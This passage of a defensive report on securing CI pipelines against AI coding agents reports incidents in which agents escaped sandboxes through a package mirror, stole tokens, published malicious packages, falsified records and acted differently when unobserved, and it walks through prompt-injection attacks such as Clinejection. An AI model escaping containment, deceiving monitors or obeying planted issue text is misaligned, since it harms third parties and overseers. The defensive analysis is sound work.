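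The sandbox column is more relevant to the invoice team because its tasks resemble ordinary development. The models also rank differently there. Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in a third of the hacking runs but never tried to cross the sandbox boundary. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in all the simulations, yet in its own figures the older Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate of sandbox crossings. A team that wants to know how an agent behaves when a build is blocked should look for a test of that situation.

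Anthropic thinks its newer models do better because of changes in training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the cause is better training or the models' awareness that they are being tested. If awareness explains much of the improvement, good test scores are weaker evidence of how the models will behave in real work.

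Models also cheat on tasks in less harmful ways. According to a summary by URIBurner (2026), METR's study of agents at four AI companies early in the year found that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. The invoice company can't use that figure to predict cheating in its pull requests, because it covers only successes on hard tasks, not all of an agent's work. Cheating may also mean only taking a shortcut to an answer, which is much less serious than stealing a credential.

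### How training can reward overstepping

OpenAI looked for the origins of the behaviour in the training of the model that did most of the damage. It reviewed the model's written reasoning and found that out-of-bounds probing of the surrounding infrastructure had increased over one training run. In one task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time. For this it received a positive reward, which can make such probing more likely.

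In the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, agents on the message board mostly discussed tasks that no model had ever solved. Such a task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. These are correlations, and an agent that has solved its task has little reason to look for help. But they fit the training example, and they suggest that a team should pay the most attention to sessions that have been stuck for a long time.

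After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of OpenAI's commercial products, including its coding agent, Codex.

A customer cannot work out from a ratio how many incidents would remain. The result also depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. OpenAI compared its products with the lighter, generic instructions it uses for research models. A company that runs the same model through its own software with a short prompt may be closer to that baseline than to Codex.

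### Hidden aims and the published risk assessments

Good behaviour in tests is only weak evidence against a hidden aim. According to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, AISI gave four Claude models safety research to do inside Anthropic's coding tool, with credible opportunities to undermine it quietly. None of the four, which did not include Mythos 5, did so unprompted.

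*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis.

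METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By then, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system during the January test, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. That break-in happened outside public use and was far from catastrophic, so it doesn't refute METR's conclusion, but it shows that the absence of known incidents can be weak evidence.

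In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low, but noted that the evidence could still support the lower rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

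Outside scrutiny of that report was limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's own text, and Anthropic could veto its publication. The reviewers report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while the company was reviewing their work.

These assessments cover only catastrophes. Leaking the invoice company's package key would be much too small to count, so a "low" rating doesn't measure the team's own risk.

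### Faulty tests, recklessness or subversion

Faulty tests, with impossible tasks and accidental internet access, clearly contributed to the summer's incidents. But AISI saw agents exceed their limits even in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, and Mythos 5 behaved much the same when there were signs that the internet was real. Ordinary development also has similar faults, such as missing packages, wrong permissions and tests that fail for reasons unrelated to the code. So even if faulty tests triggered the agents' behavior, that may not reassure customers much.

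Anthropic attributes its models' behavior to recklessness combined with biased reasoning. It found that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and sometimes tried to stop. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI likewise concluded that its agents were trying to pass their tests.

Some evidence points towards deliberate subversion. METR found that at least 20% of the agents whose transcripts it examined were interested in tampering with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when researchers described their question as a private note that its operators would not read (27% against 13%). In the PyPI run, the model called the environment simulated at 234 points in its reasoning. At 44 of these,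 a tool for interpreting the model's internal activity produced a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this last finding weak because such tools can produce false explanations.

In the cases METR saw, however, the agents always said they tampered to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. METR's transcripts covered only agents that had joined the message board, and METR did not investigate whether those agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The agent in AISI's test did deceive people, but it did so to complete its exercise.

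Recklessness fits this evidence best. That is only partly reassuring, because a reckless agent may still lie to a reviewer or alter a record if that helps it finish its task. A test job that holds the package key would expose the key whether the agent is reckless or not.

### Checking an agent without taking its word

An agent's explanation can mislead another AI model as well as a person. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a model that reviews transcripts for sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the rate rose to about 50%.

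Removing the agent's explanations from what a monitor sees does not always improve monitoring. When an internal model attacked strangers' machines, the monitor detected the problem only because the agent had described the harm in its reasoning. A team that uses one model to check another could therefore run the check twice, once with the agent's explanations and once with only its actions and their results.

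The invoice team also needs to repeat its assessment whenever the model changes, because training choices can change how the next version handles a blocked task. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure. Anthropic chose the other version because its employees found it much more usable, its alignment scores were only slightly worse, and weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. The invoice team should therefore not let the current model's good record determine which credentials its test job can reach.

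## Separating unreviewed code from credentials and networks

If the invoice company's test job holds no credentials and cannot reach the internet, it matters much less whether the agent that wrote the code was careless, hijacked or reckless. The team can achieve most of this isolation by working through its jobs in order, listing what each one can reach, moving unreviewed code onto disposable machines without credentials, tying each token to a single job, separating caches, restricting outbound traffic and closing routes through the package mirror. Doing only some of this can leave a gap, as the makers of one coding tool learned in February 2026.

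### The Cline case: from a bug report to a published package

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool that developers run in their editors or from the command line. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read and answered each new issue (a bug report or request posted on the project's GitHub page). According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands on the machine that executed the workflow. Claude was only supposed to sort bug reports, but any user could give it other instructions by writing them in an issue.

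In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes testing an attack on a copy of the repository. In every attempt, instructions in an issue title got Claude to install a package he controlled. The package's install script ran before Claude could inspect it.

Cline had sensibly restricted the triage job. Its token could read the code and edit issues but not push changes, and the publishing tokens were in other jobs. However, the triage job ran on the main branch, where GitHub let all workflows share one cache. Code in the triage job could replace the cached dependencies that the nightly release job would later load, and the replacements would then run in the same job as the publishing tokens.

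Those nightly tokens could also publish production releases. The two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and on npm Cline used the same package name for nightly and production releases. Production releases needed a maintainer's approval and did not load the cache, but an attacker with a nightly token could bypass both safeguards.

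Khan reported the problem to Cline on January 1, 2026, and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted only when he published his findings on February 9. It removed the AI workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. The team then checked a management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. The next day an anonymous person told Khan that they held working Cline credentials. He told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

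At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the still-valid token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. That version was available for about eight hours before Cline released a clean one and revoked the correct token. The only addition was an install script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that the official advisory rated the incident as low severity. The same token would have let the attacker change the tool itself.

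Khan found failures in the nightly workflow between January 31 and February 3 that looked like cache tampering. He considered the triage agent the most obvious entry point but could not confirm it, and nobody has publicly shown that the attacker got the token through an issue.

Cline has since stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It publishes to npm only through trusted publishing, so it no longer has a long-lived token that could be stolen. It now checks that a credential has been revoked by testing it instead of relying on a dashboard.

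### Agents that read text from strangers

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes et al., 2026) searched the workflow histories of about 197,000 active GitHub repositories and found coding agents in 6,345 of them, or about 3%. Of these, 4,598 still had one in early October 2026. The share was 7.9% among repositories less than a year old and 2.6% among older ones. Most of these agents appear to review code (38% of workflows) or sort issues (34%), and only about 6% seem to write code.

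Letting any GitHub user start the agent, as Cline did, is unusual. Of the workflows that start when somebody posts an issue or comment, 85% restrict who can trigger them. Only 19% state what the job's token may do, and the rest use the repository's default. These figures describe only what workflow files declare, and a repository's default may be strict. But restricting who can start an agent does not control what it reads, since a maintainer may well ask it to summarise an issue that a stranger wrote.

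Researchers reported several related weaknesses in 2026. *Lessons from the Claude Code GitHub Action RCE* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a flaw involving the same ready-made Claude step that Cline had used. Text in a GitHub issue could lead the agent to disclose the job's identity credentials, which an attacker could exchange for write access to the repository. Anthropic's example workflow had let any GitHub user start the agent. Vaughan also cites Aonan Guan, who found the same pattern in three widely used agents from more than one company.

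The software around OpenAI's Codex agent mishandled branch names, which let an attacker obtain GitHub tokens without having to persuade the model to do anything. TechRadar reports that OpenAI responded with stricter input checks, better protection of tokens inside containers, and limits on what the tokens could do and how long they lasted. Those limits would also reduce the damage from another flaw of this kind.

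In November, Worty and Madder (2026), two researchers at the security company Depi, published *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, which describes an attack route in OpenAI's Codex repository very similar to Cline's. They began with an agent that suggests labels for new issues, using planted text to run code in its sandbox. They then escaped from the sandbox, read secrets and used the shared cache to gain control over what OpenAI could publish as its official Codex package on npm.

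An attacker who already has code on a machine can also start an agent directly. Snyk reports that in August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a set of build tools, launched Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q on developers' machines with permission checks turned off. The attackers used the agents to look for things to steal.

For agents that sort issues, Khan recommends removing the ability to run shell commands or edit files. Snyk also advises against inserting an issue's text directly into the agent's prompt. This may stop crude attacks, but the agent still has to read the issue to label it. A more dependable design gives the agent no permission to change anything. The agent returns one label from a fixed list, and a separate job with no AI model checks the label and applies it, so text planted in an issue can do little more than cause a wrong label.

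### List what each job can reach

The invoice team should record who can start each job, which credentials the job holds, what storage it shares and which networks it can reach. The list below includes an issue-labelling agent that the company is considering adding.

| Job | What starts it | Credentials | Shared storage | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-labelling agent | Any new bug report | A token that can edit issues; a key to the AI service | Can read the main branch's cache | Open internet |
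| Test job | A push to a pull request, once a person approves | The job's token; the private-package key | Its pull request's own cache; can read the main branch's cache | Open internet |
| Release job | A merge | A token that can write to the repository; the right to publish the image | Can read and write the main branch's cache | Open internet |
| Deploy job | A finished release | The production cloud credential | The image store; the runner's own disk | The company's internal network |

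A team that reviewed each job separately would have missed Cline's problem, because the triage job held almost nothing of value. The team also has to check which other jobs load what each job saves. For example, anything the release job loads could influence code that runs with permission to publish.

The list takes a knowledgeable person some hours to make, and it goes out of date. Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 20% of repositories that adopt an agent workflow drop it within three months and 44% within a year, often leaving keys and permissions to clean up. The list has failed if a job manages to use something that isn't on it, or if the team finds a credential it can't match to a job. An easy test is to revoke the credentials that nobody claims and see what breaks.

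### Run unreviewed changes on disposable machines without credentials

The test job needs to run on a fresh machine that the platform destroys afterwards, with a token that can only read the code and no route into the company's network. The invoice company already uses a fresh machine, but its weak point is the private-package key.

The team has to store the key where a pull request's workflow cannot read it, such as an environment that only the main branch can use. If the team only deleted the key from the test workflow, the agent could edit the workflow file to request it again. A job that runs only main-branch code can download the private packages and save them in the main branch's cache, where test jobs can load them without a key. In March 2026, GitHub announced plans for a more direct solution, secrets tied to a particular branch or workflow, which a modified workflow would not receive.

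The key an agent uses to call its AI model poses a similar problem. Vyskočil and colleagues point out that someone who hijacks the agent could steal this key, so the team must hide it from the software that needs it. They conclude that no such secret may be inside the container or virtual machine where the agent can move freely. One way to keep the key out is to run a small proxy outside that environment, which adds the key to each request. Hostile code could still make requests through the proxy, but it could not take the key and use it elsewhere.

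Some checks will no longer work on unreviewed code. Tests against a real payment service need real credentials, so they must wait until someone has reviewed the change, and developers will find some faults later. A pull request that adds a new private package will fail until the main-branch job has downloaded the package. These delays are irritating, and people will be tempted to put the key back, intending to remove it later.

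A decoy credential can reveal that isolation has failed. The team leaves a key that grants no access in the test environment and sets an alert for any attempt to use it, since legitimate tests don't need it. Files from an earlier run on a supposedly fresh machine are another warning sign, especially on runners that the company operates itself.

### Who has to approve before a job runs

GitHub introduced an approval button for jobs started by Copilot as a preview in April 2025, and these jobs still wait for approval by default (GitHub, 2025). A repository administrator can turn this requirement off, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code could then change the repository or read its secrets.

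A similar rule now covers pull requests that workflows create through GitHub's bot account. Jobs did not previously run on these pull requests, so teams sometimes merged them untested. Since June 2026, the jobs run after a person with write access approves, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026).

The rules depend on the account that pushes the code, and GitHub cannot detect who or what wrote it. If a developer's agent pushes code from the developer's account, GitHub treats the code as the developer's and starts the test job immediately. A company that relies on the approval button therefore has to give its agents separate accounts.

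Several other approvals have similar names but do different things. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a feature, off by default, that lets an AI reviewer approve a change as ready to merge. This approval doesn't protect the test job, which has usually finished by then. GitHub also lets agents that manage issues propose changes for a person to accept. GitHub (2026) calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to edit issues can make the change directly.

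The button that starts jobs protects the team only if the person pressing it has looked at the code. If each of the agent's 20 daily pull requests takes three pushes, someone at the invoice company has to press it 60 times a day. Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers who must confirm an agent's every command to eventually give in and allow everything, and the same will probably happen here. The team would do better to remove the credentials first. Once a pull request's jobs can't obtain anything valuable, even by editing the workflow file, letting them start automatically adds little risk. Until then, the team should leave the approval rule on and accept the delay that comes with keeping a key in the test job.

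Larger organisations can also set central rules about which people, bots and events may start a workflow. GitHub (2026) put this feature into public preview in June. The platform checks the rules before a run begins, so an agent can't avoid them by editing a workflow file in its own branch. The invoice company could use them to let only two maintainers start a release by hand. The rules may block legitimate automation, so GitHub provides a trial mode that records which runs they would have blocked.

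GitHub's protections against outsiders' code also have gaps. The safer checkout step it released in June doesn't stop a workflow from fetching the same code by other means, and it doesn't cover jobs triggered by a comment. Teams that pinned the step to an exact version have to update it themselves to get the protection.

### Issue short-lived tokens tied to one job

Trusted publishing is one way to tie a token to a job. The platform gives the runner a signed statement of which repository and workflow it is running. The registry or cloud provider checks the statement against a rule the team has set and, if they match, issues a short-lived token. The team should also list each job's permissions in the workflow file so that an issue-labelling job, for example, cannot change the repository's code.

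Test and production publishing need separate identities. Khan advised Cline to publish its nightly versions under a different package name, with credentials that work only for that package. Someone who compromised the nightly job could then harm only the users who had chosen nightly builds.

The team has to set this up with every service it publishes to, and some services still accept only long-lived tokens. Renaming a repository or workflow can break the match and stop a release. More importantly, giving a credential a short lifetime does not protect it while hostile code is running inside the job. In the Claude flaw that Vaughan describes, the attacker targeted the job's identity credential itself and could exchange it for something more useful in seconds.

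The matching rules can also be wrong. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports a weakness in npm's system involving "slugs", the short names in web addresses. The affected packages had about 10 million downloads. Trusted publishing is still a clear improvement on a token stored in a repository for years, but the registry has to identify exactly the right job.

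After its incident, Cline compared the versions of its extension on each marketplace with the releases tagged in its repository and the workflow runs that should have produced them. Other teams can make the same comparison continuously. A published version without a matching run suggests that somebody has used a token outside the pipeline. After revoking a token, teams should also try to use it to confirm that it no longer works. That test would have exposed Cline's mistake eight days before the unauthorised release.

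### Keep the caches of untrusted and release jobs apart

In June 2026, GitHub closed the most direct route for an untrusted job to tamper with a release job's cache. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job now gets read-only access to the main branch's cache if it runs in the main branch's context and non-collaborators can trigger it. Cline's triage job met both conditions. Ordinary pull requests, including an agent's, can still write to a cache separate from the main branch's.

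The new rule applies based on what started the job, regardless of what the job reads. Scheduled jobs count as trusted and can still write to the main branch's cache. If the invoice company's agent labelled bug reports once a night instead of as they arrived, planted text could reach a job with the same access that GitHub removed in June. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* makes the same general point about trusted jobs that read outsiders' text. It adds that GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies host themselves, does not have this restriction.

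The safest policy, which Cline adopted, is to load no caches in jobs that have publishing credentials. The release job then has to download and build everything again, which may add several minutes. This is a minor delay for a service that releases a few times a day. Test jobs can keep their caches because they run far more often and a compromised one would do less damage. Some workflows that used to save files from an untrusted job will also need a separate trusted job to save them.

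Tampering with a cache is hard to detect. trackr.live found that GitHub's audit log did not record the cache write in the attack it examined, and that a poisoned entry looked the same as a legitimate one in the list of caches. Khan noticed Cline's problem only because a routine clean-up step had failed without producing any output. A team can check for tampering by occasionally building the same source with and without the cache and comparing the results. Harmless differences, such as timestamps, will cause some false alarms unless the build is set up to prevent those differences.

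### Restrict outbound traffic

Limiting a job's network access makes it harder for the job to send out a secret it has read. As of March 2026, GitHub's hosted runners allowed connections to any internet address, which GitHub named as one of the ways attackers had been extracting stolen credentials. GitHub announced a firewall that would run outside the runner's virtual machine, so that code with complete control of the machine could not turn it off, with a public preview due six to nine months later. Until a team has such a feature, it can run untrusted jobs on disposable machines in their own network, with a separate gateway that restricts which addresses they can contact.

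A practical approach is to first record traffic for a few weeks, then allow the destinations that normal builds need and block the rest. Many teams that run agents have at least started doing this. Ogenrwot and colleagues examined 1,120 agents built with GitHub Agentic Workflows, which turns written instructions into workflow files. About half declared a custom network policy, but only 2.7% explicitly declared a sandbox.

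Unreviewed code can potentially send data out through any site it is allowed to reach, particularly if the site accepts uploads. In May 2026, some of OpenAI's agents had access to the web through a controlled service. OpenAI reports that the agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository on that site, and that one agent then built a small web proxy there, which turned an allowed website into a relay to other sites. Limiting jobs to downloads from particular addresses would have made this harder, although a job can still put some data in the URL of a page it requests.

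Blocking network traffic breaks builds unexpectedly, because many tools silently download extra files. It also makes agents less useful. Vyskočil and colleagues count looking up missing information and installing software among the main benefits of letting an agent work unsupervised. The invoice company can keep some of these benefits by giving the agent's workspace somewhat wider network access than the test job, since the workspace holds no important secrets.

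The team should monitor blocked requests, since a sudden increase may mean that code in a job is trying to get past the firewall. But if the firewall fails and lets all traffic through, there will be no blocked requests to notice. To detect that failure, a scheduled job can try to contact a harmless address outside the allowed list and alert the team if it succeeds.

### Treat the package mirror as a possible way out

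If the invoice company blocks internet access, its builds will need an internal source of packages. A package mirror is the obvious choice, but OpenAI's agents twice reached the internet through one.

The mirror should download only from named registries, and its traffic should pass through the same kind of firewall as all other traffic. Jobs should be able to read packages but not upload files, create folders or change settings. Each job needs its own credential so the team can trace a strange request and cut off one job without stopping the others. Release jobs should use a separate mirror from agents and test jobs, because code that takes over a shared mirror could alter what goes into a release.

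An even stronger arrangement keeps the test job from contacting the mirror. One job downloads the packages listed in the lockfile without running any of them, then passes the files to a second job, which runs the tests with no network connection. Hostile code in a package or a test can then use only what is already on the machine. This works well when the list of packages is settled. An agent that needs a new package has to wait for another download, and tests that depend on outside services need a local substitute.

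A mirror is also another server to maintain, and it needs security updates promptly. Signs of misuse include unfamiliar administrator accounts, new folders, heavy traffic, uploads from jobs that should only download, and requests for things that aren't packages. Given OpenAI's experience, a team should also investigate an unexplained outage as a possible intrusion.

### OpenAI's redesign

On July 9, two of OpenAI's agents separately gained administrator rights on the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. The second then tried to reach the internet. The outbound network controls initially blocked it, but it got around them through the mirror, which was a shared service.

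Under OpenAI's new design, code that the company considers high-risk or untrusted must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, which separate the code from the underlying computer more strongly than ordinary containers do. Network controls restrict each sandbox, both at the sandbox itself and in the surrounding cluster of machines. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. It is also adding controls intended to stop a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

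A second layer helps most when it fails independently of the first. If each layer lets through one escape attempt in 100 and their failures are unrelated, about one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But if both layers rely on the same vulnerable mirror, an agent that controls the mirror can get past both, and the second layer adds almost no protection. Removing or hardening shared services may improve OpenAI's security as much as the extra network controls do.

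High-risk workloads can't have direct or indirect internet access, but the design still lets some of them use a service that supplies cached web pages. Other research workloads can use it to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves the case. In May, agents used an earlier web service of this general kind to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI says the new service is subject to the same security controls, and it plans to test the boundaries regularly with its own models. It is also adding decoys and automated probes to detect failures.

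OpenAI also wants staff to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. On July 19, agents stole the pipeline tokens two hours and 40 minutes after the first alert, so a pause under this rule would have come in time to prevent the theft.

The stricter design will be less convenient for researchers. OpenAI says its earlier rules balanced security against usefulness because some work needed packages or web pages. More of that work will now need an exception, and someone will have to decide each case. Exceptions also tend to remain after they are no longer needed, so OpenAI will have to review them to keep the design strict.

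The loss of realism from removing internet access is harder to judge. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, and AISI had given its agents internet access partly to match those conditions. A test without internet access may underestimate what a model could do. A simulated internet can restore some of the missing resources, but it also gives the model good reason to think that nothing it touches is real, and in the summer models used that belief to excuse real attacks.

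Isolation can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to contain. The first agent to misuse OpenAI's mirror had been asked to complete a spreadsheet without access to the files it needed. Stricter limits will create more tasks like that unless someone checks that each task can be done without the internet and gives the agent an acceptable way to stop. Even so, the case for isolation is strong when the alternative is to run dangerous tests where agents can reach other companies' servers, because an intrusion can't be undone, while OpenAI can accept less accurate measurements of some abilities for a while.

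The choice is easier for the invoice company because its tests need only a known set of packages and a sample database, so cutting them off from everything else makes them only slightly less realistic. The deployment runner is harder to secure because it has to stay inside the company's network and hold the production credential. Since the team can't remove that access, it should use the machine only for deployments and never run a pull request's jobs on it.

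## Choosing, pinning and delaying third-party packages

Isolation limits what a bad package can do while the tests run, but it doesn't help once the team merges the package. The release job then builds the package into the image, and the production servers run it alongside customer data. The invoice team therefore has to decide which packages to allow and make sure every machine installs exactly what the team approved.

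Suppose an agent opens a pull request that adds a date-formatting package, which brings in four others. The pull request changes one line in the list of direct dependencies and a few dozen in the lockfile, and the tests pass. They would also pass if the package were unnecessary, had a known security flaw or came from an impostor.

### How agents choose packages

Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in popular GitHub repositories, from 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people. For each package that a pull request added or updated, they checked whether the chosen version had a published vulnerability at the time. Agents chose a known-vulnerable version 2.46% of the time, and people 1.64%. A patched version existed in about 87% of the agents' cases. Moving to the patched version required a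 major upgrade, which may break existing code, for 37% of the agents' vulnerable choices but only 13% of the people's.

Overall, the pull requests by agents fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, while those by people fixed 1,975 and introduced 659. But the two groups were probably doing different work. The researchers don't know whether the tasks were comparable, and the people's pull requests averaged nearly ten dependency changes, against fewer than two for the agents'. Some of the people were presumably doing bulk updates, which fix many old vulnerabilities at once. The difference in version choice, which is less than one percentage point, is better evidence than these totals.

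Agents do much worse when the project's own instructions are wrong. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked agents to read the files of small Python projects, install the dependencies and check that the program loaded. Each of the 12 scenarios contained a trap, such as a misspelled package name, an untrusted download source or a version with a known vulnerability. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness (the software that carries out the model's commands), running most scenarios ten times per combination and the rest 30 times. They counted a trap as caught only if the agent avoided or flagged it before installing anything.

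Agents almost always corrected obvious misspellings of package names, but they were less reliable when the wrong name was a plausible variant, such as the right name without its hyphen. The coding tool Cursor installed the wrong package in 28 of 30 such runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. Most combinations of coding tool and model also installed packages from untrusted sources, probably because many companies legitimately use extra sources of their own. No combination refused to install a vulnerable version in any of 270 runs. Opus 4.8 often named the vulnerability, but only after installing the package.

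Whether an agent caught an untrusted source depended as much on the harness as on the model. Opus 4.8 caught one such source in all ten runs inside Claude Code but in only nine of 30 inside GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught a different source in none of ten runs in Claude Code but in all ten in Copilot. A team therefore can't assume that a model will catch untrusted sources as reliably in another product.

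Instructions helped only with the problem they mentioned. In three OpenAI models, the most specific prompt about package sources raised detection of a hidden source from 0% to 93% but left detection of vulnerable versions at zero. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to check versions, it refused the vulnerable one in all ten runs, up from two. The models can evidently catch problems that they miss during a routine installation, and a team that relies on prompting has to think of every problem in advance.

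Wrong instructions also occur without an attacker. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a scan of 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors and large companies, in which researchers looked at files the sites publish for AI models to read. On 120 sites, about 2%, these files pointed to a package or domain name that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that reported back when run. The first report arrived within an hour. Claude Mythos 5 used the same kind of gap when it published its malicious package on PyPI under a name from a fictional company's setup instructions.

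### Invented package names

A model can also make up a package name on its own. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails. But an attacker who notices which names models tend to invent can register one. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack "slopsquatting" in April 2025.

The best-known measurements of how often models invent packages come from a 2024 study of 16 models by Spracklen and colleagues. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) reports that the study found rates of 5.2% to 21.7% for Python and 2.4% to 6.9% for JavaScript. Those figures still circulate, but the models tested are now old. Hillah and colleagues had six models, most of them newer, write 1,734 pieces of Python code. On realistic programming tasks, the models invented packages at a rate near zero,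 after the researchers accounted for packages that have different names in code and in the registry.

Small models that people run on their own computers still have the problem, mainly when prompts are adversarial. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, gave a model with 8 billion parameters 300 prompts and let it retry once if a detector flagged a package. Even with the retry, it failed on 0% to 10% of prompts in the most routine categories and 40% to 73% in the most adversarial ones. Some of the adversarial prompts themselves named packages that did not exist.

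Half of the 179 names the detector flagged were already registered on PyPI. It flagged these only because the packages' public details looked suspicious, which doesn't show that attackers had registered them. One name, "pil", accounted for 36 of the roughly 90 registered cases, and it is the name Python code uses for Pillow, a well-known image library. Still, the result shows that checking whether a name exists is not enough.

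The invoice team uses a large commercial model, so the risk that the model follows a wrong package name in a document is probably greater than the risk that it invents one. In a control test by Bagmar and Saraf, a project used a common package that its documentation never mentioned, and all seven models worked out the right name every time.

### Checking the date package

The reviewer should first ask whether the invoice service needs the package. The programming language or one of the 600 existing dependencies may already format dates well enough. Additions made up 45% of the dependency changes by agents that Singla and colleagues examined, though the data doesn't show how many were necessary. Suppose the package is justified because the invoices need dates in a calendar that the existing tools handle badly.

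The reviewer then has to check that this is the right package. The agent's description doesn't help, because an agent that has picked an impostor will describe the package it meant to pick. It's better to find the package name on the project's official website or in its code repository and compare it character by character with the name in the pull request. The registry page shows who publishes the package, how long it has existed and whether its owner changed recently. Some packages also come with provenance that links them to a particular repository. The download address should belong to the company's usual source.

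The four indirect packages should get a shorter version of the same check. The reviewer can't read all their code, but can notice if one of them is two days old or has nothing to do with dates.

A program can do much of this work before anything runs. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a program of about 400 lines that stops an installation if the package's name closely resembles a popular one, its source is unknown, it is very new, or the version has a published vulnerability. It caught 10 of the 11 traps they tried, and its name and source checks wrongly stopped only five of the 1,000 most popular packages. They designed it with those traps in mind, so it would probably do less well against new ones. It also covers only one way of installing Python packages.

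The program missed a trap in which an error message recommended a real but unrelated package. Every agent caught it, because the project's files did not mention the package. A fixed check and a careful agent therefore work well together if the check runs in the agent's workspace as well as in the pipeline, since the agent has usually installed the package to try it out before the pull request appears.

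### How a lockfile check works

Once the team has accepted a version, it has to make sure that every machine gets the same files. A list of direct dependencies often gives version ranges. For example, the entry for the date package might accept any version from 3.1 up to 4.0. When the agent adds the package, the package manager (the tool that finds, downloads and installs packages) chooses exact versions of the package and the four others it needs, then writes them to the lockfile, usually with a download address and digest for each.

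On the next installation, the package manager reads the lockfile instead of choosing versions again. It downloads each file, computes a digest of its contents and compares it with the recorded one. If they differ, the installation stops before any of the package's code can run. Modern digest algorithms make it impractical to create a different file with the same digest.

Many package managers also have a strict mode, which stops with an error if the lockfile doesn't match the list of dependencies. The ordinary mode may update the lockfile instead, which can bring in versions that nobody has reviewed. The invoice team should use strict mode in every pipeline job.

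If a script doesn't pin its packages to specific versions, a review of it can go out of date the same day. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which an agent's script named a package but no version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong, because the harmful version did not exist yet. The next time someone ran the script, it would have fetched the newest version. Pinning would have prevented this with almost no effort from the script's author.

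### Pinning workflow components

The package lockfile doesn't cover the ready-made steps that workflow files use. A workflow file can refer to one of these steps by a label, such as the branch "main" or the version tag "v4", or by a commit, which is one saved state of the step's repository.

The owner of a repository can move a label to different code without changing the invoice company's workflow file. Red Hat (2026) warns that a job which takes a step from a branch runs whatever code is there at that moment, often with access to a write token, deployment keys or cloud secrets. The owner, or someone who has stolen the owner's account, can usually move a version tag too, even though it looks more permanent than a branch. A commit's identifier, by contrast, works like a digest. Git, the system that stores the code's history, computes it from the contents, so changed code gets a different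 identifier.

A team that pins by commit has to update the pins itself to receive security fixes. The pin also covers only the step's own files, so any program the step downloads while it runs, or any other step it calls by label, can still change. It is worth reading a new step's code before approving it for the release job, to see what else the step fetches.

### What pinning cannot do

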